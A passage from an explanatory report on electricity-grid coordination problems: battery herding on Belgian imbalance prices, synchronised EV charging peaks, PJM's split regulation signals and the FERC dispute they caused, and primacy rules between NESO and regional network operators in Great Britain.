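Belgium has a price loop of this kind. Its grid operator, Elia, charges or pays energy companies when they depart from their schedules, and encourages departures that help balance the grid. It publishes an estimate of the price every minute to guide the companies.

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) used market data from 2023 to simulate more batteries following this price. The batteries receive the price about two minutes late. Each charges at full power below one price, discharges at full power above another and otherwise waits. If the grid is 100 MW short and 300 MW of batteries discharge, the shortage becomes a surplus of 200 MW. The price then falls, and the batteries may start charging.

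With 200 MW of batteries, balancing costs fell by about 12.5%. Above 200 MW, costs rose again, and from 450 MW they were higher than with no extra batteries, because the operator had to buy reserves to correct the overshoots. The battery owners still made a profit, so they had little reason to stop. The swings were also hard to see in billing data, which is based on 15-minute averages, because the surpluses and shortages within each period cancelled out.

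This is hunting, but in a simulation where the batteries' decisions don't account for their own effect on the price. Evidence from the real market is indirect. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) shows that the gap between Belgium's published estimates and the final prices has grown, and notes that the formula leaves out how companies will react. The growing gap is consistent with overreaction but could have other causes.

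### A cheap hour that everyone shares

Automated consumers can also overload a network when prices are fixed a day ahead and demand cannot feed back into them. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) models 100 German houses whose combined demand peaks at 143 kW. Suppose 50 of them each add a car that needs 5 kWh a night and charges at 11 kW. If all 50 cars start together in the cheapest hour, they draw 550 kW for about 27 minutes. Spreading the same charging evenly over eight hours would draw only 31 kW. The price reflects supply and demand across the country, not the load on the local transformer.

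The same thing can happen with heat pumps. *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (2026) simulates a local network in which cars and heat pumps each minimise their own cost. Their demand concentrates between midnight and 5 a.m. and loads the transformer to 253% of its rated capacity, compared with 138% if all the cars instead start charging at 6 p.m., on top of the evening peak.

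The best field evidence comes from an Alberta experiment reported in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). In July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 202 electric cars to three groups. The first stayed on a flat price. The second received 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging off-peak, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. or from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. The third received the same reward for charging at any hour, but let software schedule it. Few real transformers yet serve many electric cars, so the researchers grouped the cars by ten on virtual transformers and calculated how far each group's charging exceeded transformer capacity.

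| Average overload per transformer (kWh each hour) | Peak hours | Off-peak hours |
|---|---|---|
| Off-peak reward, before | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Estimated effect of the reward | −0.77 | +0.96 |
| Scheduled charging, before | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| Estimated effect of the schedule | −0.72 | −0.15 (not significant) |

The off-peak reward cut overloads by 70% in peak hours and raised them by 133% in off-peak hours. Each period covers 12 hours a day, so the total overload grew by only about 10%, but much of it moved to the time when the night rate begins. The size of these overloads depends on the assumed capacities, which Bailey and colleagues deliberately weighted towards tight limits.

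Trials and meter data elsewhere show the same shift. Hirth reviews a Dutch randomised trial of 600 households that paid extra for drawing more than 5 kW. When the fee applied only from 5 p.m. to 2 a.m., charging moved to after 2 a.m., and the new overloads in groups of ten homes outweighed the relief earlier in the evening. An all-day fee had no effect on the groups' combined peak. In data from a Danish network operator for 2023 to 2025, 76% of the times when demand exceeded capacity fell in the cheap night hours, and the load on one transformer reached 50% above its rating. These data cover one residential substation for a week, plus some industrial sites, and have no comparison group. In the United States, according to Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026), customers generally set their cars to charge soon after the expensive period ends.

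All of this is synchronised switching, not oscillation. The prices in the Alberta and Dutch trials followed a timetable and could not respond to the charging, so these trials do not test the theorem about feedback.

### The case for real-time prices

Economists favour real-time prices because such prices encourage people to use electricity when it is plentiful, which lowers peak demand. Many electric cars charging in the cheapest hour could overload local networks, but Hirth argues that researchers have exaggerated this danger. Of the 38 simulation studies in his review, 34 fix the prices in advance, which leaves out the effect of demand on price. Millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour would make that hour more expensive, and some would then charge at other times.

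In his own simulation, based on German data for 2025, half of the houses have a car that responds to prices and can sell electricity back to the grid. If prices are held fixed while the cars respond to them, the local peak rises by 260%, after adjusting for the 18% growth in total consumption. If prices and charging adjust to each other until both settle, the peak rises by 5%. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) makes the same argument about home batteries.

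Feedback is helpful in Hirth's model and harmful in the one by Roozbehani and colleagues because of timing. In the €50 market, suppose consumers could respond within the same period as the 500 MW jump. The price would then be

50 + 10 ÷ (1 + 0.02*k*)

which is €55.56 at 40 MW per euro and €54.55 at 60. A stronger response now makes the price steadier. The instability in the theorem requires a price based on old demand, and that assumption fails if retailers predict their customers' response correctly and include it in their bids. Such prices could coordinate consumers exactly under ideal conditions.

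Hirth, who runs an electricity consultancy, assumes that retailers predict correctly, though he notes that anecdotal evidence suggests they currently don't. His result also depends on cars being spread evenly across the country, because a national price barely responds to demand from one street with many cars. If only a quarter of local networks have this many cars, their peaks rise by 78%. In a scenario for 2035 with much more wind and solar power, the increase is 43%, because cheap hours are more common and extra demand raises prices less in those hours.

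### Remedies

Randomised start times are the simplest way to break up a synchronised peak. Hirth reviews a simulation of ten US networks in which cars that all started charging when the cheap rate began raised the residential peak by 20%, while random starts lowered it by 5%. In the network with cars and heat pumps, random starts kept the transformer at 79% of its capacity, although Hirth's table gives 112%, a slight overload, for what appears to be the same simulation. A random delay costs the owner nothing if the cheap rate lasts all night. With hourly prices, it can push charging out of the cheapest hour, so a program that minimises the bill may override it.

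Damped price updates deal with oscillation in the same way as the incremental rule for inverters. If the operator in the €50 market moves the price only halfway to its calculated value, the factor at 60 MW per euro changes from −1.2 to −0.1. Damping is less reliable when supply and demand are curved. Roozbehani and colleagues tried forecasts based on several past periods of demand, which have a similar smoothing effect. The forecasts could calm small disturbances when θ\* was as high as about 3, but they did not stabilise the market from every starting point once θ\* exceeded 1.05.

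Damping also weakens a useful signal. Bruninx and colleagues tested a Belgian price formula that averages the costs of the reserves in use, whereas the current formula can follow the cost of the most expensive reserve. The averaged price gave the lowest balancing costs with 300 MW or more of batteries. With fewer batteries, it gave higher costs because it encouraged less help with balancing.

Another approach is to settle prices through repeated bidding before they take effect. The operator announces a provisional price, a car books its charging, and the operator updates the price before the next car books. Any overshoot then occurs in the planned schedule rather than in actual demand. Flath and Gottwalt, whose work Hirth reviews, simulated this with 900 households and local wind power. A price based on the wind forecast and not updated between bookings raised peak demand to about 11 times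 its level under a flat tariff. Updating the price after each booking brought the peak well below the flat-tariff level. The updated price followed demand in the same small network, so it included local information that a national price lacks.

A local capacity limit restricts the transformer's load directly. When a central program minimised cost within such a limit, the transformer in the network with cars and heat pumps peaked at 102% of its capacity instead of 253%. But the program filled every cheap hour up to the limit, which did not account for reactive power and losses, so the transformer was slightly overloaded for 12.75 hours a week. A program that minimised the peak instead of cost did not raise it above the original 38%.

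Limits on each household are easier to administer. Turk et al. (2025), in *Designing distribution network tariffs in the US*, support charges for subscribed capacity, under which customers pay according to the maximum power they reserve. But households can each lower their peak and still peak at the same time. *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices* (2026) simulates Swedish networks in which every car is electric. Adding a fee based on each household's peak made the median network's peak 36% lower than with hourly prices alone. The fee also caused fewer problems than ordinary charging habits where a transformer served only a few customers. But where a transformer served tens to hundreds, households still charged in the same cheap hours, so more than ten times as many customers had an overloaded transformer as with ordinary habits.

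Network charges can instead follow the load on the local transformer. In a Utrecht field trial that Hirth reviews, such charges reduced transformer congestion by 21%, from 1.6% to 1.3% of the time. The trial also capped charging during the cheapest periods to prevent a delayed peak.

Scheduled charging performed best in Alberta, where drivers overrode it in fewer than 1% of sessions. But those drivers had volunteered for the experiment, and 20 of the 70 cars in the scheduled group left before the end, partly because of software faults. In *If you build it, they may not come*, Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026) tested how many people would join, using 12,174 households with electric cars in San Mateo County, California, whether or not they had shown any interest. Of the households that received the offer, 1.0% signed up without payment and 4.6% signed up for $40 a month. Those who joined rarely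 switched the scheduling on. Some households were also offered a wider gap between peak and off-peak prices, which had no measurable effect on when they used electricity.

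## Batteries and the frequency-regulation signal in PJM

PJM operates the grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, D.C., according to the trade publication Utility Dive. It sends each battery that helps balance the grid a new instruction every few seconds and pays the owner for following it accurately. This leaves the owner much less choice than a household has in responding to an electricity price. In 2014, batteries that followed these instructions sometimes made power shortages worse, because PJM had designed the instructions to account for the batteries' need to recharge.

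### One correction, two signals

The area control error (ACE) is negative when PJM is short of power and positive when it has too much. PJM regularly gives power stations new output targets so that supply follows demand. A service called regulation corrects the moment-to-moment errors that remain.

A regulation provider offers the number of megawatts it can move above or below its normal output. PJM's signal ranges from full raise to full lower. A 10 MW battery discharges at 10 MW on full raise and charges at 10 MW on full lower.

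Steam power stations take minutes to change their output but can hold the new level for as long as they have fuel. Batteries respond within 200 milliseconds, according to a PJM staff paper (2017), but the first ones on its grid typically stored only enough energy for 15 minutes at full power. If such a battery starts half full, it can charge at full power for only 7.5 minutes before it is full.

From 2012, PJM therefore sent out two signals, a slow one called RegA and a fast one called RegD. It used low-pass filters, which work like running averages, to separate lasting imbalances from brief ones. In a simplified version, the slow part moves halfway towards the needed correction at each step, and the fast part is whatever is left:

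slow part = old slow part + 0.5 × (needed correction − old slow part)

fast part = needed correction − slow part

Suppose the area is suddenly 400 MW short, the shortage later halves, and the power stations can add at most 200 MW. All figures in the table are in megawatts.

| Step | Needed correction | Slow part | Power stations deliver | Batteries deliver (fast part) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
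| 1 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 400 | 350 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 4 | 400 | 375 | 200 | 25 | 225 |
| 5 | 200 | 288 | 200 | −88 | 112 |
| 6 | 200 | 244 | 200 | −44 | 156 |

The batteries' contribution shrinks even while the shortage stays the same. At step 5 the shortage is smaller, but the running average still reflects the earlier, larger shortage. The fast part therefore becomes negative, and the batteries start to charge while the area is still 200 MW short.

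PJM designed the RegD signal to return to neutral, with as much charging as discharging, within 15 minutes. The *Order on Contested Settlement* (2020) from FERC, the federal regulator of wholesale electricity markets, explains that this made a battery less likely to run out of energy, which would have reduced its pay and left it unable to help in the next period. But PJM calculated RegA and RegD separately, so RegA did not compensate for RegD.

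### Two hours in autumn 2014

PJM's *Problem Statement Example(s)* (2015) gives readings from two hours when RegD moved the wrong way. The combined figures below assume RegA stayed at its limit throughout.

| | 20 October, 8–9 a.m. | 12 November, 6–7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 200 to 760 MW short | 690 to 1,425 MW too much |
| RegA | 210 MW (full raise) | −340 MW (full lower) |
| RegD | from 286 to −170 MW | from −320 to 320 MW |
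| RegA and RegD combined | from 496 to 40 MW | from −660 to −20 MW |
| RegD's share of regulation | 75% | 45% |

(PJM's slide prints the November imbalance with minus signs, but it also describes ACE as high and RegA as lowering output, so the signs are probably a mistake.)

In both hours, RegD cancelled most of what the power stations were doing. This counteraction differs from that of the two controllers with different setpoints in one room because a single operator issued both commands. The upper layer's command had come to include a lower-layer limit, the small amount of energy in a battery. It then applied that limit to every provider that followed RegD, whether or not the provider shared it. Of the roughly 570 MW qualified to follow RegD, PJM lists 420 MW as hydroelectric plants and only 136 MW as batteries. Many hydro plants can run for much longer than 15 minutes.

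### Why the share of RegD mattered

A few batteries charging at the wrong time would do little harm, because the power stations could outweigh them. If *s* is RegD's share of the regulating capacity, the worst case has RegA at full raise and RegD at full lower:

net correction = (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*

A share of 20% leaves 60% of the capacity working in the right direction. A share of 42% leaves only 16%, and a share of 50% leaves none.

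PJM based the 42% figure on observation. According to PJM's *Fast Response Regulation (RegD) Resources Operational Impact*, when RegD provided more than that share and its signal "timed out", the dispatcher had few resources left and might have to use reserves kept for other purposes. This problem was most frequent in the morning and evening, when demand changed quickly. The document gives RegD's average share as above 42%, but PJM's slides give it as 32–34%, so it isn't clear how often the problem occurred.

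These shares are in "effective megawatts", which depended on a "benefits factor". With a factor of 2, one megawatt of RegD counted as two megawatts of RegA. The factor started high and fell as more fast providers joined, because each extra one was less useful. PJM came to believe that the curve it used to set the factor overvalued RegD and led it to buy too much.

FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2024) describes how PJM used the benefits factor to choose providers but ignored it when paying them. One megawatt from a battery earned the same payment whether it counted as two megawatts, at a factor of 2, or half a megawatt, at a factor of 0.5. PJM had seen many hours with a factor below 1, when fast providers could still earn full pay despite being worth less to the grid per megawatt than a power station.

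Providers also earned money for "mileage", the total distance their output moved up and down. FERC had required such payments since 2011 to reward accurate responses. But accuracy meant following the signal, so a battery counted as accurate even when it followed RegD by charging during a shortage. The owners complied with PJM's rules and built the kind of storage its payments rewarded. Utility Dive reported that by mid-2016 PJM had about 265 MW of grid-connected storage, 160 MW of it installed in 2015, and that developers were working on about 700 MW more.

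In December 2015 PJM lowered the maximum share of RegD from 62% to 40%, and to 26.2% in certain morning and evening hours. This limited the damage without changing the signal.

### Conditional neutrality

PJM replaced the controller on 9 January 2017. The new one still sent RegA and RegD, but it calculated them together:

1. The controller reverses the sign of ACE to get the correction the area needs, then applies proportional and integral control to it.
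2. It adds a "neutrality bias", calculated in step 5, and smooths the result with a time constant of 150 seconds. This is RegA, which can't exceed the power stations' capacity.
3. It subtracts RegA from the correction found in step 1 and smooths the remainder over about 10 seconds. This is RegD.
4. It adds up RegD over time to estimate how full the batteries are, assuming they started half full.
5. It multiplies the accumulated energy by a gain that rises as the batteries get closer to full or empty. This gives the neutrality bias.
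6. If ACE is very large, it switches the bias off.

Suppose the batteries are low and the bias is 50 MW. The power stations can again add up to 200 MW. Once the filters have settled, the signals are:

| Needed correction (MW) | RegA | RegD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | −50 | 0 |
| 100 | 150 | −50 | 100 |
| 300 | 200 (limit) | 100 | 300 |

In the first two rows, the power stations produce 50 MW more than the grid needs, and the batteries recharge with the extra power. In the second row the batteries charge during a shortage, as they did in 2014, but now the power stations cover the shortage. In the third row the power stations have no headroom left, so the batteries have to discharge even though they are low.

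PJM called this primacy rule conditional neutrality. Correcting ACE comes first, and the batteries get their energy back when there is capacity to spare. This puts the batteries at a disadvantage during long imbalances, when RegD can stay at full raise until they are empty or at full lower until they are fully charged. The controller also relies on a model of the batteries' charge instead of their actual charge, and PJM acknowledged that some batteries dropped out earlier or later than the model predicted.

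### The owners' complaint

Battery owners had bought equipment for the old signal. The Energy Storage Association, the industry's trade group, counted ten projects, totaling about 285 MW, that were designed to return to neutral within 15 minutes. The new signal extended this to 30 minutes. In April 2017 the association and two developers, RES Americas and Invenergy, complained to FERC. Invenergy said the change forced its batteries to operate outside their design limits and caused "severe and irremediable damage". AES told PJM that its batteries in Ohio and West Virginia were doing "twice the work for half the revenues".

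PJM replied that under the old signal, hundreds of megawatts had at times stayed energy-neutral while hindering its control of ACE. It considered the new signal a reliability matter that didn't need FERC's prior approval. PJM's independent market monitor argued that Invenergy had supplied no evidence of physical or financial damage. Some of the lost income had other causes. Utility Dive reported that regulation prices had fallen from about $43 to $15 per megawatt-hour because natural gas became cheaper, and AES partly blamed the limits of December 2015.

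The Energy Storage Association's *Regulation Market Issues Senior Task Force Proposal* offered to give up neutrality for battery owners if PJM removed the limits on storage. Batteries that ran out of energy would get lower performance scores and earn less, so owners would have a reason to build larger ones. The association objected to PJM's plan to value all fast providers by their average performance, because the owner of a larger battery would then earn nothing extra for it. It also asked why the signal stayed out of balance for so long. The slower layer that sets the power stations' targets normally corrects lasting errors.

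FERC ruled in 2018 that PJM had to put the benefits factor and the signal's parameters in its official tariff, but it did not decide the question of harm. The parties negotiated a settlement, which FERC approved in March 2020. For 42 months, the affected batteries would follow the 30-minute signal, and PJM would accept their offers if they asked for no minimum price. PJM would pay them according to the higher of their current performance score and their average score from before the 2017 change. A battery whose performance dropped 7% or more below its recent level would lose these terms until it recovered. In return, the owners promised not to oppose a future single signal on the grounds that it wasn't neutral.

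The market monitor and Dominion, a utility, objected that customers would pay for this and get little in return. Invenergy, citing PJM, put the total cost at about $8 million. FERC judged the package reasonable compared with more litigation, but did not decide whether the new signal had damaged any batteries.

### California's method

California's grid operator, CAISO, recharges batteries through the energy market instead of through other providers of regulation. Every five minutes it estimates how much energy a participating battery will have and schedules a purchase or sale to make up the difference:

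energy to buy = preferred energy level − estimated energy level

If a battery should hold 0.94 MWh but is estimated to hold 0.99 MWh, CAISO schedules it to sell the extra 0.05 MWh over the next five minutes, at a rate of 0.6 MW. The regulation signal itself doesn't have to return to neutral.

*A Comparison of Strategies for Managing Energy Constraints of Energy Storage* (Moring and Mathieu, University of Michigan, 2023) simulated both methods on a small test grid with one 3 MW battery, using 14 days of PJM's real ACE data scaled down to fit. Both methods kept the battery from running full or empty. The extra generator movement this required averaged 5.238 MWh a day under PJM's conditional neutrality and 0.941 MWh under California's method.

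PJM's controller didn't account for the energy a battery loses when it charges and discharges, so in the simulation the owner had to buy energy every few hours to replace it. California's method avoids this, but the operator needs regular information about every participating battery. California's method could in principle work with batteries alone, whereas PJM's needed enough power stations on RegA to recharge them.

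Moring and Mathieu had to guess some of the settings, including the level of ACE at which PJM switched the bias off, and they recommend testing how much these settings matter. The gap is more than fivefold, but it comes from one battery on a model grid.

### From two signals to two products

PJM eventually abandoned neutrality. In its 2024 filing to FERC, it objected that the design made power stations change their output to help batteries recharge when ACE didn't require it. These changes in output were the purpose of the 2017 bias, and they made it harder to see how much regulation the grid needed and why.

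On 1 October 2025, PJM replaced RegA and RegD with a single signal for all participants. According to PJM's *Regulation Redesign Phase 1* (2025), the new signal is on average faster than RegA and slower than RegD. PJM also dropped the benefits factor, so one megawatt from a battery no longer counts as several.

Batteries performed well at first. Olaleye (2025), in *Regulation Redesign Phase 1 Production Update*, reports an average performance score of 94% for storage in October, compared with 93% on RegD in September, although the new scoring was stricter. Total storage fell slightly, from 247 MW to 232 MW, so a few units that would have scored poorly may have left. Prices were less steady and reached $33,897 per megawatt-hour in one five-minute interval. Most of the price reflects what the most expensive provider gives up by not selling energy, which can be very high when a large plant supplies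 only a fraction of a megawatt of regulation.

The second change split the signal at zero into two products, RegUp above zero and RegDown below it, each with its own offers, requirements and prices. A battery owner can still sell both and have the battery follow the whole signal, or can sell only one, such as RegUp when the battery is nearly full. This lets the owner, who knows the battery's actual state, make the decision about charge. Wind and solar farms, which usually can't raise their output, can sell RegDown alone.

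PJM had planned the split for 1 October 2026, but its supplier's software was about eight weeks late. Power producers asked for a longer delay to avoid a major change in winter, when the grid is under most strain. PJM (2026) replied that eight weeks was enough, and FERC accepted the new date. The split took effect on 1 December 2026 (PJM Inside Lines, *Regulation Redesign Enters Final Phase*, 2026).

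A simulation by PJM staff for a 2026 IEEE conference provides the best evidence of what splitting the regulating reserve product in two might achieve. *Reliability Assessment of Regulating Reserve Product Bifurcation in PJM*, by Bhattacharjee, Benner and colleagues, modelled one week from each season of 2024, first with a single product and then with two. A violation is a ten-minute period in which the average area control error (ACE) exceeds a set limit.

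| Week | Average size of ACE, one product (MW) | Average size of ACE, two products (MW) | Violations, one product | Violations, two products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 175 | 140 | 16 | 0 |
| Summer | 240 | 217 | 203 | 202 |
| Autumn | 173 | 137 | 11 | 0 |
| Winter | 166 | 134 | 11 | 4 |

Most of the improvement came from downward regulation. With separate products for each direction, the market could use cheap steam plants and fast hydro plants to reduce output without requiring them to keep room to increase it. In the spring week, surpluses exceeded the available downward regulation 11 times, down from 218. Upward regulation improved much less, and in summer shortages exceeded the available upward regulation 423 times, up from 406.

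The simulation assumed perfect forecasts and cost-based offers, so real results could be worse. It is also weak evidence about batteries, which provided only 3–9% of the regulation in each simulated week.

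## Local network management and national balancing in Great Britain

In Great Britain, the commands that cancel each other come from two organisations, rather than from a single operator as in PJM. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps supply equal to demand across the country, while regional companies called distribution network operators keep the power on their own lines within safe limits. When NESO pays a generator on a local line to change its output, the regional company's software may change a neighbouring generator's output by the same amount in the opposite direction.

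### Two operators, one line

The two kinds of operator used to have little to do with each other. The *Primacy Rules Framework* (2025) from the Energy Networks Association, which represents the network companies, explains that NESO's job once depended mainly on large power stations connected to the high-voltage transmission network. As wind and solar farms replaced many of those stations, NESO came to rely more on smaller generators and batteries on the regional networks. Meanwhile, the regional companies had growing incentives to use their existing lines more fully instead of building new ones.

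Network operators can offer new generators a curtailable connection. This lets a solar farm connect to a line that can't always carry its full output, but the farm has to accept cuts to its output when the line is full. A generator with a firm connection can export its full capacity whenever the network is intact.

Regional companies make these cuts with active network management (ANM). This software measures the flow through a substation or line, lowers the output of curtailable generators when the flow reaches the limit, and raises it again when there is room. Most schemes work on the principle of last in, first out, so the newest generator loses its output first. If local demand is left out, the rule on a full line is:

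curtailable output = line limit − firm output

### How ten megawatts disappear

Suppose a line can carry 40 MW. Wind farm A has a firm connection and produces 20 MW. Wind farm B has a curtailable connection and could produce 30 MW, but the software holds it at 20 MW. The country has too much power, so NESO pays A to cut its output by 10 MW.

| Stage | Wind farm A (MW) | Wind farm B (MW) | Total on the line (MW) |
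|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| A cuts its output | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| The software releases B | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The national surplus is unchanged, so NESO has to pay someone else to remove it. A did what NESO asked and is entitled to its payment, and B earns money from another 10 MW. Everyone here has followed the rules, though generators can sometimes game these redispatch payments.

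A building's pressure controller cancels a grid operator's request to slow the fan in much the same way.

The software can release only as much output as it was holding back, so the loss is sometimes partial:

net reduction = reduction NESO buys − min(reduction NESO buys, output held back)

If B could produce only 26 MW, the software would be holding back 6 MW, and NESO would get 4 of the 10 MW it paid for.

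NESO has a similar problem when it needs more power. Suppose it pays a gas engine with a firm connection to produce another 10 MW on a full line. The software then has to cut a curtailable solar farm's output by 10 MW to protect the line. NESO has again paid for no net change in power, but this time the solar farm loses income.

*ANM* (Syed and Emhemed, 2023), the final report of the ANM–Balancing Co-ordination Demonstration (ABCD) project, describes a simulation of the conflict. A generator outside the software's control followed a national instruction to cut its output from 20 to 11 MW. The software detected the spare capacity and let two curtailed generators, and to some extent a third, produce more. When the instruction ended, the first generator returned to its previous output, the flow on the line exceeded its threshold, and the software had to cut the other three again.

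NESO can't avoid the problem just by refusing to buy from curtailable generators, because wind farm A had a firm connection. According to ENA, NESO knew which of its providers had curtailable connections, but not which shared a line with curtailable neighbours. Rules that stop a provider from selling two incompatible services don't help either, since A sold only one.

### Four conflicts and four rules

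A line reaches its export limit when local generation exceeds local demand by as much as the line can carry out of the area, and its import limit when local demand exceeds local generation by as much as the line can carry in. At either limit, NESO may want more power on the system, from extra generation or reduced demand, or less power, from reduced generation or extra demand, which gives four cases.

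| | NESO wants more power | NESO wants less power |
|---|---|---|
| Line at its export limit | Case 1: the regional company cuts other generators | Case 2: the regional company releases curtailed generators |
| Line at its import limit | Case 3: the regional company lets other customers use more | Case 4: the regional company makes other customers use less, or local generators produce more |

In cases 1 and 4, NESO's action pushes the line into its limit, so the regional company has to counteract it to protect the equipment. In cases 2 and 3, the action moves the line away from its limit. The equipment is not in danger, and the regional company counteracts the action only because it gives spare capacity back to customers it has restricted. The import cases are less common for now because ANM mostly manages exports and the companies seldom adjust demand in real time.

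The framework covers four primacy rules that determine in advance which operator gives way. It calls regional primacy "DSO primacy" because the companies act as distribution system operators.

| Rule | How it works | Result for the two wind farms |
|---|---|---|
| No primacy | Each operator acts on its own needs | A cuts 10 MW and B adds 10 MW |
| Regional primacy | The regional company warns NESO, which buys elsewhere | A and B both stay at 20 MW, and another generator cuts 10 MW |
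| NESO primacy | The regional company makes sure that NESO's action takes effect | A cuts 10 MW and B stays at 20 MW |
| Joint primacy | The operators agree on a rule for each location and compensate whoever loses | Either of the two previous results, with compensation |

"No primacy" is the default where the operators have no formal rule. The name is slightly misleading, because the regional company's software responds last and its action always prevails. Under regional primacy, the regional company still has priority, but NESO receives a warning before it spends money.

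ENA treats joint primacy as NESO primacy with compensation and doesn't estimate its cost separately. Compensation moves money between parties, so it doesn't change the total cost to the system, but it matters a great deal to the generator that would otherwise lose income.

### Why neither operator should always win

Which rule is cheaper depends on whether NESO's action moves the local network towards its limit or away from it. In case 1, a gas engine producing 10 MW and a solar farm producing 30 MW share a 40 MW line. NESO wants the engine to provide reserve, which means standing ready for two hours to produce another 10 MW.

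Under NESO primacy, the regional company would first have to cut the solar farm to 20 MW and keep the spare capacity unused for the full two hours. The line would then export only 30 MW, so NESO would have to buy 10 MW elsewhere to replace the lost solar power. ENA says that doing this to obtain 10 MW of reserve "appears self-defeating". Under regional primacy, NESO would buy the reserve elsewhere and the solar farm would keep running.

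ENA estimates that case 1 would cost about £26 million a year under regional primacy and £40 million under NESO primacy. These figures include the price of flexibility and the income that customers lose, but not the cost of the new data and software that either rule would need. ENA had little data on how often conflicts occur, so its ranking of the two rules is more reliable than the amounts. Regional primacy was cheaper under every reasonable set of prices that ENA considered. That could change if local flexibility became much cheaper, or if NESO had fewer alternatives on the transmission network.

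In case 2, NESO primacy is better. Wind farm B produces 20 MW under either rule, so NESO primacy causes no extra curtailment. Under regional primacy, NESO cannot use A and has to pay for a reduction elsewhere, which may cost more. Under NESO primacy it can use A, provided that the software does not change B's output. Any saving still has to cover the cost of changing the software, which ENA did not estimate.

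The lower-of-two-budgets rule from data centres helps to explain the difference. When NESO asks wind farm A to cut 10 MW, it effectively lowers the line's limit from 40 to 30 MW, and the software can apply the lower limit. When NESO asks for more power, it sets a minimum, which may be higher than the line can carry.

ENA describes one exception, in which NESO could increase generation at a local network limit and still achieve its aim. NESO sometimes needs inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, which slows changes in frequency. It could turn up a generator with high inertia and let the software turn down a solar farm, which provides little or none. The changes in power would cancel, but the system would gain inertia.

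### Hold mode

NESO primacy in case 2 needs software that can leave spare capacity unused. The ABCD project built a test version between June 2022 and May 2023, at a cost of about £283,000. Its partners were NESO's predecessor, the regional company National Grid Electricity Distribution, the software company Smarter Grid Solutions and the engineering consultancy WSP. The new function, called hold mode, works as follows:

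1. NESO instructs a generator to reduce its output and notifies the regional company.
2. The regional company's control system passes the notice to the ANM software.
3. The software stops the combined output of its curtailable generators from rising above its current level.
4. When NESO's instruction ends, the software releases the generators in their usual order.

Like the bias in an area controller, hold mode prevents one controller from treating another's deliberate action as something to correct.

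The ceiling applies only to the combined output. In one test, a curtailable generator stopped producing during the hold, and the software gave its share to another. Hold mode can also prevent generators from being released and then curtailed again shortly afterwards, as happened in the simulation without it.

The partners tested the system offline, because a trial on a real network would have been riskier and taken too long. They fed prepared data into the software in 20 scenarios, which included different line limits and curtailment orders, and partial communication failures. Syed and Emhemed report that hold mode resolved the conflict for one generator and for two, whether or not the ANM software controlled them, and when several instructions overlapped. The first version had caused unwanted curtailment, so the developers revised it.

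Even the revised version lost some of the reduction. In one test, two generators went from 20 and 21 MW to 15 MW each, a reduction of 11 MW. They had to start reducing output before the instruction's official start time, but hold mode began only at that time. By then, the software had already given about 4 MW of the freed capacity to neighbouring generators. Starting the hold earlier would fix this, but the software would need data on when each generator will begin to reduce output and how quickly. NESO already has this data in its balancing system.

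The project did not test requests for more generation, changes in demand or a complete communication failure. It found practical obstacles to sharing data. NESO and the regional companies probably use different identifiers for the same generator, so someone has to match them. The test sent NESO's instructions as text messages through a part of a control-room protocol that few systems support.

An earlier project estimated that this kind of coordination would save about £44 million a year across the UK through lower balancing costs and more competition among providers. Syed and Emhemed expect benefits of about £70 million a year from ABCD. Both figures are forecasts. The ABCD team planned a full financial analysis but couldn't obtain past data on curtailment, export prices or the headroom created by NESO's instructions.

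### Who loses when the software holds back

Under hold mode, wind farm B stays at 20 MW even though the line has room for its full 30 MW. B loses out compared with having no primacy rule, when it would have gained 10 MW whenever NESO paid A to cut. Compared with regional primacy, B loses nothing, because NESO would have paid for a cut elsewhere and B would have stayed at 20 MW.

B's owner may still object, having agreed to cuts only when the line is full. ENA says the regional companies need to check whether their connection agreements allow cuts when the line has spare capacity, and that even a permitted cut may go against the spirit of the agreement. B's owner may be entitled to compensation, depending on how the companies interpret the agreement and the industry's connection rules.

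Compensation for curtailment also depends on when a generator connected. Generators that accepted ANM before April 2023 receive none. Those that have connected since then have an annual cap on curtailment, and the regional company must pay them for any curtailment above it. Syed and Emhemed note that the cap covers only curtailment caused by limits on the regional network, not the transmission network. A hold at NESO's request does not clearly fit either category, because the regional line has spare capacity and the instruction comes from the national operator.

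Generators with firm connections can also lose. Without a primacy rule, NESO learns that the gas engine's extra output tends to be cancelled out, and values it less. Regional primacy shuts the engine out of NESO's market while the line is full, and NESO primacy means someone has to pay to make room for it. ENA points out that the owners may not have known about this risk when they paid for a firm connection.

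### What had changed by late 2026

The energy regulator, Ofgem, has given Elexon the job of aligning local and national markets. Elexon, which administers the settlement of Britain's wholesale electricity trades, became the "market facilitator" on 12 December 2025. It writes common rules for buying flexibility, which NESO and the regional companies must follow under their licences. Elexon's chief executive had promised that the first set would include "new, broader primacy rules" (Stanley, 2025).

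The first set was narrower than that. Elexon's *Market Facilitator* (2026), a self-assessment from May, reports that only the first increment of the primacy work had become a market rule. Working groups were still discussing the wider framework, and the operators had been slow to sign an agreement to share the necessary data. In July, Elexon revised its plan for the period to March 2028. Energy Live News' *Elexon resets flexibility market plan* (2026) lists primacy and coordinating competing instructions among the topics Elexon will examine. The plan doesn't cover the system operators' operational decisions, so Elexon can set the rules but won't direct the generators.

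NESO has made more progress in one of its own markets, the Demand Flexibility Service, which pays households and businesses to use more or less electricity at particular times. NESO (2026) reports that the service has used regional primacy since April. If a regional company forecasts that an event would endanger its network, NESO can exclude the providers concerned. The service ran 56 events between its relaunch in April and the end of June, 33 to reduce demand and 23 to increase it.

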